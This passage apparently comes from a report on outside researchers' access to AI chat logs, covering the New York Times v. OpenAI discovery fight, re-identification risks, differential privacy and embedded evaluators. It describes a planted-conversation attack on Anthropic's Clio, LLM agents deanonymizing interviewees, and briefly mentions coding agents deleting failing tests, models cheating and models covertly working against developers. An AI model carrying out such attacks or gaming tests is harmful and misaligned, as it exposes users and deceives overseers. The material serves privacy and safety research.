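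Bargaining over the sample began a week after the May order, when the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI (2025) described what followed in a later court filing. The company offered 20 million in June. The publishers asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million, and in August they chose the conversations from a list of metadata. OpenAI then started unpacking them and removing identifying details.

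OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, while the publishers wanted all of them. On 7 November, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. She refused to reconsider on 3 December, and the next day she ordered OpenAI to give the conversations to the authors' lawyers too. Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026.

### Relevance, burden and privacy

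The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were specifically relevant to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI proposed to find these with search terms and software that matches runs of words. It would provide metadata for the rest, such as automatic labels, but not the text.

Wang held that the whole sample was relevant, because conversations without copied text could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI's method would probably have found most word-for-word copying. But the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's labels for more than 99.99% of the conversations, much as readers of its usage studies do.

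OpenAI was in a weak position to claim that handing over the sample would be a burden, because it had already spent two and a half months preparing all of it. Wang wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind about handing the sample over or had prepared it as a tactic or for some other unexplained reason, and that none of this looked good for the company.

OpenAI's privacy argument was more serious. The company said that its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but not the private things people had written about their finances or immigration status. It said these users were not part of the lawsuit and had no chance to object. It also complained that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models. That comparison has some merit, although the Times had claimed a legal privilege for its reporters that few ChatGPT users could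 claim.

Willison (2025) quotes a letter in which OpenAI warned of "a dangerous precedent" that would let anyone suing an AI company demand tens of millions of conversations. OpenAI argued that courts do not allow people suing Google to dig through millions of users' emails. The publishers, filing jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

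*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that Wang relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the recipients could do with the data. She also noted that another court had ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million records in a music copyright case. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so the judge in that case did not have to weigh users' privacy against a demand for the whole sample.

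ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That test is lenient, and passing it does not mean Wang chose the best balance. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretaps. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than the people wiretapped in that case, because they had voluntarily given their words to a company that keeps them in the normal course of business. This reasoning may be sound law, but it fits poorly with the privacy expectations Nicholas described.

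Privacy specialists were less alarmed than OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) quotes Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, who could not imagine the publishers' lawyers trying to identify users. Kriger criticized OpenAI instead, arguing that a company serious about privacy would not collect so much data. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, called OpenAI's resistance reasonable as public relations but not as a legal response.

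### Who can read the conversations

Under the protective order, only the publishers' lawyers and expert analysts may see the data, according to Bloomberg Law. They cannot share it without permission or use it commercially. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company also set up controls to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. The public learns only what the parties put in their court filings, mostly percentages, and many passages are redacted in the public versions.

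OpenAI made its first delivery on 15 December 2025. In a later brief, the News Plaintiffs (2026) reported that OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. The publishers say that this version still hid many of their names and web addresses, which made their articles harder to find. Heavy redaction protects users, but in this case it also hid evidence against OpenAI.

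The publishers also dispute whether the sample is representative. OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers say the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web and drew on their current articles.

It later emerged that OpenAI had other collections of conversations. The publishers say that by June 2023 OpenAI had already removed identifying details from 78 million conversations for its own tests of regurgitation, although it later told the court that it could not search large sets of logs for particular content. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it had installed a filter against regurgitation.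 *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the two sides were to discuss privacy safeguards for these logs in a confidential meeting.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and deleting evidence. They want Wang and Stein to bar the company from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat the logs as proof of substantial regurgitation. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people unconnected to the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because most of the key testimony is blacked out in the public version of the publishers' brief.

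The publishers had a similar dispute with OpenAI over access to its training data, which their experts had to inspect on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers complained that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, stopped searches that were still running and erased their results. OpenAI says the erasure followed a change the Times had requested, and the Times only needed to run its searches again. Researchers could face the same problems in any secure environment run by the company they are studying.

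### Twenty-four copied passages

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Stein to decide the case without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that, in the 20 million conversations, its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying from the publishers' articles. It also lists the rates that the publishers' experts found. The last column below converts each rate into a number of conversations.

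| Expert working for | Rate of regurgitation | Equivalent in 20 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The New York Times and Daily News | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

The publishers' rates probably differ partly because each expert looked for different articles. But The Intercept's rate would amount to only 0.4 of a conversation out of 20 million, so its expert must have used a larger denominator, perhaps by counting individual answers or adding other logs.

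Only a very large sample could have produced these numbers. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, 100,000 conversations would most likely contain no copied passages, and the 250,000 in each of Anthropic's pilot studies would contain 0.3 on average. OpenAI calls the rate minute, and the longest passages the experts identified were only 29 and 43 words long. Still, at that rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copied passages. The count excludes close summaries and depends on a sample that the publishers consider skewed.

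The experts also ran laboratory tests. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 of the publishers' works and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. Experts for several publishers used over 250 million prompts, some on models unavailable to the public, and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of their works. Unlike the logs, which show how often ordinary users received copied text, these tests show what a determined person can extract from a model.

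By November, Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals but had not yet ruled on fair use.

### Why researchers cannot use the same route

The case weakens any claim that sharing conversations on this scale is technically impractical. In August 2025 an OpenAI witness estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. That is three or four days of work, plus computing costs and the time needed to retrieve and unpack the logs. OpenAI delivered the first version about four months after the publishers chose their sample, even though it fought the order for part of that time.

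None of this gives independent researchers access, because discovery serves the parties to a lawsuit. A university team that wanted to know how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice would need a legal claim against OpenAI and the money to pursue it. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity. A researcher hired as an expert can read the conversations only to help with the case, and cannot publish a separate paper about them.

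The lawsuit also determines what people look for in the conversations. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer once in every million messages, the 20 million conversations would contain at least 20 such answers, but the publishers' experts have no reason to search for them and no right to publish what they find.

The sample covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT. The publishers say OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs and told them it did not control its enterprise customers' logs. So even a successful lawsuit might not produce the trace of a coding agent working inside a company such as the payroll firm.

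Other lawsuits may deal more directly with safety. By November 2025 OpenAI faced at least half a dozen claims that it had released psychologically manipulative and harmful models, and Sag "absolutely" expected similar demands for logs in such cases. Some of the results could become public at trial. But each demand gives AI companies a reason to keep fewer records. Kenneth Suh, a lawyer who advises on AI and privacy, told Bloomberg Law that data useful to a business "can become part of litigation", so companies should understand why they keep it. If companies respond by deleting conversations sooner, users will have more privacy but researchers will have less to study.

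## Privacy: how shared data can expose people, and what protects them

When OpenAI tried to keep ChatGPT conversations from the publishers suing it, the company argued that its software could remove names but not the private things people had written. Anyone who wants to share chats has the same problem. A hip registry stores each operation as a short list of fields, so its staff know which fields are risky. The people running the SHRP 2 driving study knew that their main risks were face videos and location traces. But in a chat, the revealing detail could be a daughter's name in a cover letter, an unusual job, a dispute in a small town or a habit of phrasing.

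### AOL's search logs

In August 2006 the American internet company AOL published its users' searches on its research website, with each account labelled by a number instead of a name. According to World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), the data contained 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts over three months, or about 32 per account.

The New York Times soon identified AOL user No. 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, according to a passage quoted in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006). She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes in a nearby subdivision and for several people named Arnold, and she often looked up her friends' illnesses. AOL removed the data and apologised, according to *AOL user identified from search records* (iTnews), but anyone who had downloaded the file could keep it.

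Arnold could be identified because the account number tied her searches together; no single search identified her. WildChat conversations can be linked in a similar way, because the dataset includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address along with their country and state. Hicke and Tomlinson used these fields in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* to connect conversations that probably came from the same person. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) also connected chats that seemed to come from one person using several addresses, but did not try to identify anyone.

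### What chats and their metadata reveal

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found personal data in 35% of its participants' conversations, and in more than half of those about mental health. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found personal health information in about 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. Two-thirds of these disclosures were fairly mild, such as lifestyle tracking, but 3.6% of all conversations fell into the two highest risk categories.

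WildChat's creators used software to remove names and email addresses. Later studies still found sensitive details, which the creators then took steps to remove, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).

A language model can also infer things that users never mention. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, religion or similar traits, then had a model guess each person's traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.26 and 0.52 for always guessing the most common answer.

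The country result is less impressive than it looks, because writing in Portuguese is enough to suggest that someone is Brazilian. The paper is also unclear about whether place names were left in the messages. The model mistook half of the women for men, often because they asked technical questions, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Wrong guesses can also harm people, for example if an advertiser uses them to decide who sees a job offer.

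Withholding the text does not remove the risk entirely. Some AI services use a "router", which reads each request and sends it to a cheap or an expensive model. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveyed eleven routers and related systems and found that at least six could record which model each request went to without storing the request itself.

Chen then tested routers on 1.7 million real requests. One router sent medical requests to the stronger model 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. A program that saw 20 routing decisions from each of two people, one who often asked medical questions and one who never did, could tell which was which 71% of the time. The evidence is preliminary because the result missed the study's 75% target and the labels for medical requests had failed a quality check. Still, sharing metadata such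 as routing decisions instead of text may protect privacy less than it seems to.

### Removing names

In December 2025, after redacting some details, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, and used an AI model with web search to match six of them to specific publications, including theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, also identified some of the interviewees, as well as pseudonymous users of the technology forum Hacker News.

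Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some of them could reasonably have taken this as a promise of anonymity.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that they could verify, or 3.4%. They could not tell how many people they had missed. To measure the risk on interviews where they knew the right answer, they generated 822 artificial ones from public information about real people, and the best models named the right person in almost half. When they then masked the names in a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3%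 of them.

That figure is probably too high for ordinary chatbot users, because the artificial interviews were based on people who had publicised themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The 3.4% figure is a better guide, although it comes from professionals describing their work. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but researchers would then be studying partly invented conversations.

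### Minimum group sizes

Even when a company publishes only aggregates and sets a minimum group size, readers can sometimes recover a hidden number. In an example from Anthropic, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as "low" frustration and 29% as "medium". The company has suppressed the only other category, "high", but readers can work out that it contains one conversation because the percentages must add up to 100%.

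Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes someone, which it usually would not, because nobody knows whose conversation it was. But if the 100 conversations came from one small workplace and the hidden category was "looking for another job", a manager might be able to guess whose it was.

Two statistics that are harmless separately can also reveal a private fact when combined. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) gives the example of a company that publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who make up one team, earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both figures can calculate that the sixth earns €70,000.

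Even a large group doesn't keep its members' answers private if they all give the same or similar answers. A manager who learns that the whole team completed a survey and nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5 knows that each member gave a 3 or lower.

A company can hide a second category or round its percentages to prevent some of this. Anthropic also draws a new random sample for each study, so outsiders cannot subtract one study's results from another's.

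### Planted conversations

An attacker could also try to influence the summaries by having conversations with the chatbot. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on their own copy of Clio, the tool Anthropic now calls Insights. They mixed invented medical chats with real ones from WildChat. They added conversations written to land in the same cluster as a target's chat and make the published summary repeat details from that chat.

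An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could learn their medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when the attack appeared to work. Fewer chats were vulnerable in larger samples. Tamkin and colleagues had reported that private information fell to undetectable levels in Clio's summaries of 5,000 conversations, but they tested ordinary traffic, so their result doesn't tell us how well the tool protects privacy when someone writes text to fool it.

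Anthropic says the attack is possible but far too difficult to be worth attempting. It reveals a study's sampling dates only afterwards, and random sampling makes the attack much harder. If Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 50 planted conversations in the sample would have to create about 50,000. Even then, the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample.

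Annamalai and colleagues respond that the Imperial College audit did not consider an attacker who knows a study's design in advance, as outside researchers or their acquaintances might. They doubt that better filters will be enough without a formal privacy guarantee. Kairouz also helped develop Google's Urania, which offers such a guarantee, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives.

Anthropic's argument seems stronger for a single study of Claude's general traffic. It would be weaker for a permanent programme with a predictable schedule, or for a study that sampled most of the conversations in a small group.

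### Secure environments

A secure environment can stop researchers from taking copies, but not from recognising someone in the data. A researcher who reads a colleague's account of a dispute at work will still remember it after logging out.

The EDPB's draft states that technical, organisational and contractual restrictions are not enough by themselves to make data anonymous. In one example, a research institute has strong security and prevents its staff from copying a table of medical data, but it still has to consider staff mistakes, hackers, and authorities that might demand the table. The institute concludes that nobody likely to obtain the table would know whether a particular patient was in it, which makes it hard to match a record to that patient. Chats rarely have this protection, because the text can reveal who wrote it.

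Zaman and Garimella nevertheless recommend secure environments for chat data, contracts that forbid re-identification, and regular tests of what someone could infer using a model. These measures seem sensible, as long as nobody describes the data as anonymous.

### Differential privacy and Urania

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as a conversation. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

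Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The privacy parameter ε limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. A second parameter, δ, lets the change exceed that limit by a small amount. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, adding one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

A company can protect a count by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which usually gives small errors and occasionally large ones. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × k/ε, where k is the largest number of conversations any one person may contribute. With ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 if each person may contribute one conversation and about 28 if each may contribute up to 20.

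| True count | Typical error, one conversation per person | Typical error, up to 20 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.03% |

As in Facebook's link data, noise added to protect privacy barely affects large counts but can make small ones useless. Those small counts may describe the people a safety researcher most wants to study. A company could keep the noise low by including only one conversation per person, but researchers could then no longer track how individuals change.

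Each new question also weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. After ten questions with ε = 1, the total is 10, and the limit rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. The company must either add more noise to every answer or ration the questions, which makes it hard to explore the data freely.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a differentially private counterpart to Clio at Google. It works in four steps:

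1. Software groups similar conversations, using a differentially private method to choose the centre of each group.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops those that appear too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts.
4. A language model writes a summary from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

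Because the last model receives only keywords, it cannot copy a private sentence into the summary, but the summary loses detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on public chats. Without added noise, Urania covered 91% of Clio's topics. It covered 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strictest. Even at the strictest setting, the values of ε added up to at least 4. An AI judge usually preferred Urania's summaries, but this means little because it gave both methods less than 1.4 out of 5 on average.

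Urania's privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is much weaker for someone who discusses a rare illness in 20 conversations. Liu and colleagues leave this problem for future work. OpenAI's *Signals* reports have a similar limit because they protect individual messages. Urania is an early attempt, and *SHIP* (2026) already compares five methods that have formal guarantees.

### Europe's three tests of anonymity

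The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) propose three tests for whether data are anonymous. The draft updates a 2014 opinion and was open for comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

| Test | Data pass if | How a chat could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No combination of details is unique to one person | The user mentions being the only vet on a small island |
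| Linkage | Nobody can match the data to other information about the same person | The user pastes in a paragraph and later publishes it under their own name |
| Inference | Nobody can draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an identifiable person from the data | A summary shows that everyone in a known team has asked about depression |

General knowledge does not count as a meaningful inference. If a study finds that nurses often ask chatbots about burnout, a reader may guess that a particular nurse has done so, but the finding is not personal data about that nurse.

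Data are anonymous if they pass all three tests. If they fail one, they need further analysis, which may still show that they are anonymous. A dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, so 43 matches among Anthropic's 1,250 interviews are far too many. Anthropic says it now assesses its releases of Insights data against the three tests.

Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. A set of chats might be anonymous to a university but not to the AI company, which can match them to accounts. Data can stop being anonymous over time, too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper, and advises organisations to repeat their checks.

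Aggregate data can pass these tests, but full conversations rarely will. Researchers who need the full text therefore have to handle it as personal data, under rules such as those for vetted researchers. Users may also reasonably expect to be asked for permission first.

### What users have agreed to

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Each person also judged 30 hypothetical cases of data sharing. They found sharing more acceptable if users had consented, or if the conversations were anonymised or had personal details removed. It made no detectable difference whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising.

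A survey of 300 people could miss small differences, but researchers still should not assume that users will welcome them just because their purpose is good. One of the things these users cared about was anonymity, which is very hard to promise for full conversations.

Using a service is also different from agreeing to take part in research. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, found that six large American developers appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. They warn that this may undermine purpose limitation, the principle that a company should use data only for the purpose it collected them for. The same principle applies to research, since someone who asks a chatbot about a rash wants an answer and has not volunteered for a study.

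Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that AI companies have stretched the idea of consent in other ways. At the time, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down could let a company use the whole conversation for training, even if the user had opted out. If Google's reviewers had read a chat, Google could also keep it for up to three years after the user deleted it.

Supporters of research access can reply that strangers already read people's chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate possible answers. The contractors do not see usernames but sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, including where the person may live. OpenAI filters out personal details but admits that the filter can miss some. One person who works with the prompts did not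 think users knew that people were reading them. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human reviewers.

This is a good reply to any company that says its users' privacy rules out all human readers. An approved researcher in a monitored environment may well pose less risk than hundreds of contractors. But the reply does not show that users have consented to either, and every additional reader adds some risk.

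Companies could ask users for consent through a separate setting for research. WildChat's users explicitly agreed to publication, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* defends such collections because outsiders cannot verify the aggregates that companies publish. Because users would volunteer, the sample would have the same biases as donated chats. The setting would also give no choice to people who never used the chatbot but appear in other people's conversations. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 12.8% of turns contained information about family or friends. A woman who asks for advice about her brother's drinking, for example, could share details about him without his consent.

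## Commercial obstacles: secrecy, customers, cost and control over publication

AI companies would have commercial reasons to refuse researchers access to chats even if every user consented. Competitors could learn from the records, and lawyers could use them in court. Companies that give outsiders access often keep some control over what those outsiders publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with outside evaluators over how much control the companies should have.

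### What a competitor could learn

Usage data show where demand is growing. If a weekly table showed that Brazilian lawyers' use of Claude had doubled, OpenAI could direct its sales staff to lawyers in Brazil. The data also show where a product fails, which a competitor could use in its advertising. Records of how people got past a safeguard would help others do the same.

Agent traces are probably the most valuable records. A trace shows how an agent divides a task, which tools it uses and how it recovers from mistakes, so a rival with millions of traces could train its own agent to imitate them. Researchers could promise to keep the traces from rivals, but the promise would be hard to enforce once copies had spread.

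The case for secrecy is much weaker for aggregate data. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish figures on what people do with their products, and Anthropic put the results of its pilot online for anyone, including competitors, to download. They would be unlikely to do this if rivals gained much from it. Tesla's fears about releasing its robotaxi crash narratives also proved largely unfounded.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing resources and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. A researcher studying how often coding agents tamper with tests does not need information about either.

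### Business customers

Anthropic's pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and OpenAI's ChatGPT study excluded business plans. Agents do much of their work for businesses, so outside researchers have seen very little of it.

Businesses have good reasons to object to sharing their data with researchers. A bank's prompts may contain its clients' finances or its plans to buy another company. If the bank's contract lets the AI company use its data only to run the service, the AI company can't give the data to a university. Anthropic's definition of a privacy breach includes this kind of harm even when no individual is involved, such as linking a recognisable company to unannounced product plans.

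The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from industries such as finance, biotech and energy to improve their models, but that many firms are wary of trusting them with it. These firms would probably be even more wary of sharing it with an academic who offered them nothing in return.

Microsoft's study of M365 Copilot Chat shows that a company can publish aggregate data on business use without exposing its customers. An AI company could use a similar system to answer outside researchers' questions, if its contracts allowed that.

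A study of the Claude app that leaves out API customers also can't show how safely the same model behaves inside another company's product. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that a product built on a model through its API may lack many of the safeguards in the developer's own app. The business that builds the product is responsible for adding its own. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many businesses do this, or how well.

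### Lawsuits and reputation

Strauss and colleagues call the companies' secrecy "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". Detailed logs can contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. By early 2025 AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, and Character.AI faced claims that its companion chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

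Companies also have reason to fear inaccurate findings. Anthropic's Insights tool, for example, sometimes labels conversations containing ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a published study reported 5,000 such conversations under that label, a lawyer could quote the number in a complaint, and Anthropic would have to examine the conversations to show that most were harmless. Companies that publish nothing would avoid this problem.

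A company that refuses to share records with researchers may still have to produce them in court, as OpenAI did when it had to hand over 20 million conversations. But injured users could learn from published research that they have a case, and could use it to help prove that the company knew about the problem. This legal risk is a real drawback for the company, but from the users' point of view it is one of the best reasons to publish.

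### Staff time

Anthropic says its programme is hard to expand because the pilot was slow by the standards of an AI company and took a lot of resources. Most of those resources were probably staff time for support and review.

Anthropic did not say how many hours this took, so outsiders can't estimate how many studies it could support. A later project gives some idea of the effort required of researchers. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff there were equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

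A company of Anthropic's size is probably constrained more by a shortage of skilled staff than by money. A privacy specialist who spends a month checking outsiders' results can't spend that month on the company's own products. A small developer would find the same work much harder to afford. Charging researchers for staff time, as the SHRP 2 driving study does, would reduce the burden but favour well-funded teams.

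### Conditions for evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome "embedded" evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR, published a letter setting out its conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

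According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter called for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors. It also said evaluators should be able to speak to the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation. Each company should admit several evaluators with different specialities and views, which would make it harder for the company to rely on one friendly group.

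Amodei said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks, quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026).

The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. Proposed safeguards included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, since someone who has seen how Anthropic trains its models would still know it while working at OpenAI. But few groups can do this work, and METR has since made agreements with both companies. METR could still work with both at once under a ban on individuals, by sending different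 people to each, but not under a ban on whole organisations.

Another person told Reuters that the information that companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a description of how a company rewards its model during training might explain why the model cheats and help a competitor copy the method.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave Reuters a milder account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. Anthropic kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, but usually removed secret details and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts.

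The anonymous sources described an earlier stage of the talks. They said that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control, and one said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Both accounts may therefore be accurate. But Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluators is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A company can correct a newcomer's mistakes without the power to block the report.

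### What the companies removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers its eleven weeks at the company. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

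METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. This makes it harder for readers to rely on METR's summary, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and outsiders cannot see that evidence to check.

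Companies can publish reports without heavy redaction. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted only five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property, and METR thought these labels appropriate, although one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Having an outside reviewer read the redacted passages and judge the reasons for removing them gives readers some protection against a company that calls an embarrassing fact a trade secret.

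OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

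Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, so they may hear more than the academics who worked with Meta did. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it may also keep things that only employees know out of the report.

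### How much deployment data embedded evaluators see

So far, embedded evaluators have mostly looked at how companies build and test their models. METR's work at Anthropic drew on interviews and internal data about benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, such as unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

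Internal use is also real use, and in one respect it is easier to study than customers' use. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to work covertly against their developers while OpenAI's staff were using them. If a coding agent deletes a failing test inside OpenAI, the company should have both the agent's trace and the later history of the code. In the payroll example, different parties held the equivalent records.

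The results might not apply to customers. OpenAI's engineers know its models unusually well and may catch mistakes that a developer at a payroll firm would miss. The assessors also would not learn how often ChatGPT gives the public dangerous medical advice. The September letter's demand for the same data as internal assessors could extend to customers' conversations, if internal assessors have access to them. But letting another group of strangers read those conversations would raise privacy problems.

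### Terms of service

Researchers without special access can test a chatbot through an ordinary account, but the company's terms of service may forbid the experiment. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They started with Anthropic's, the most extensive, and checked each clause against the other companies' rules.

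All five companies prohibited abuse of their platforms, often including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A researcher who wants to find out whether a safeguard works usually has to make such an attempt. Other rules affect research on people:

| Company | What its terms restrict | Research this could affect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | National security or intelligence work without its approval | Studies of online extremism |
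| OpenAI | Classifying people by their behaviour or inferring sensitive traits | Tests of what chats reveal about their authors |
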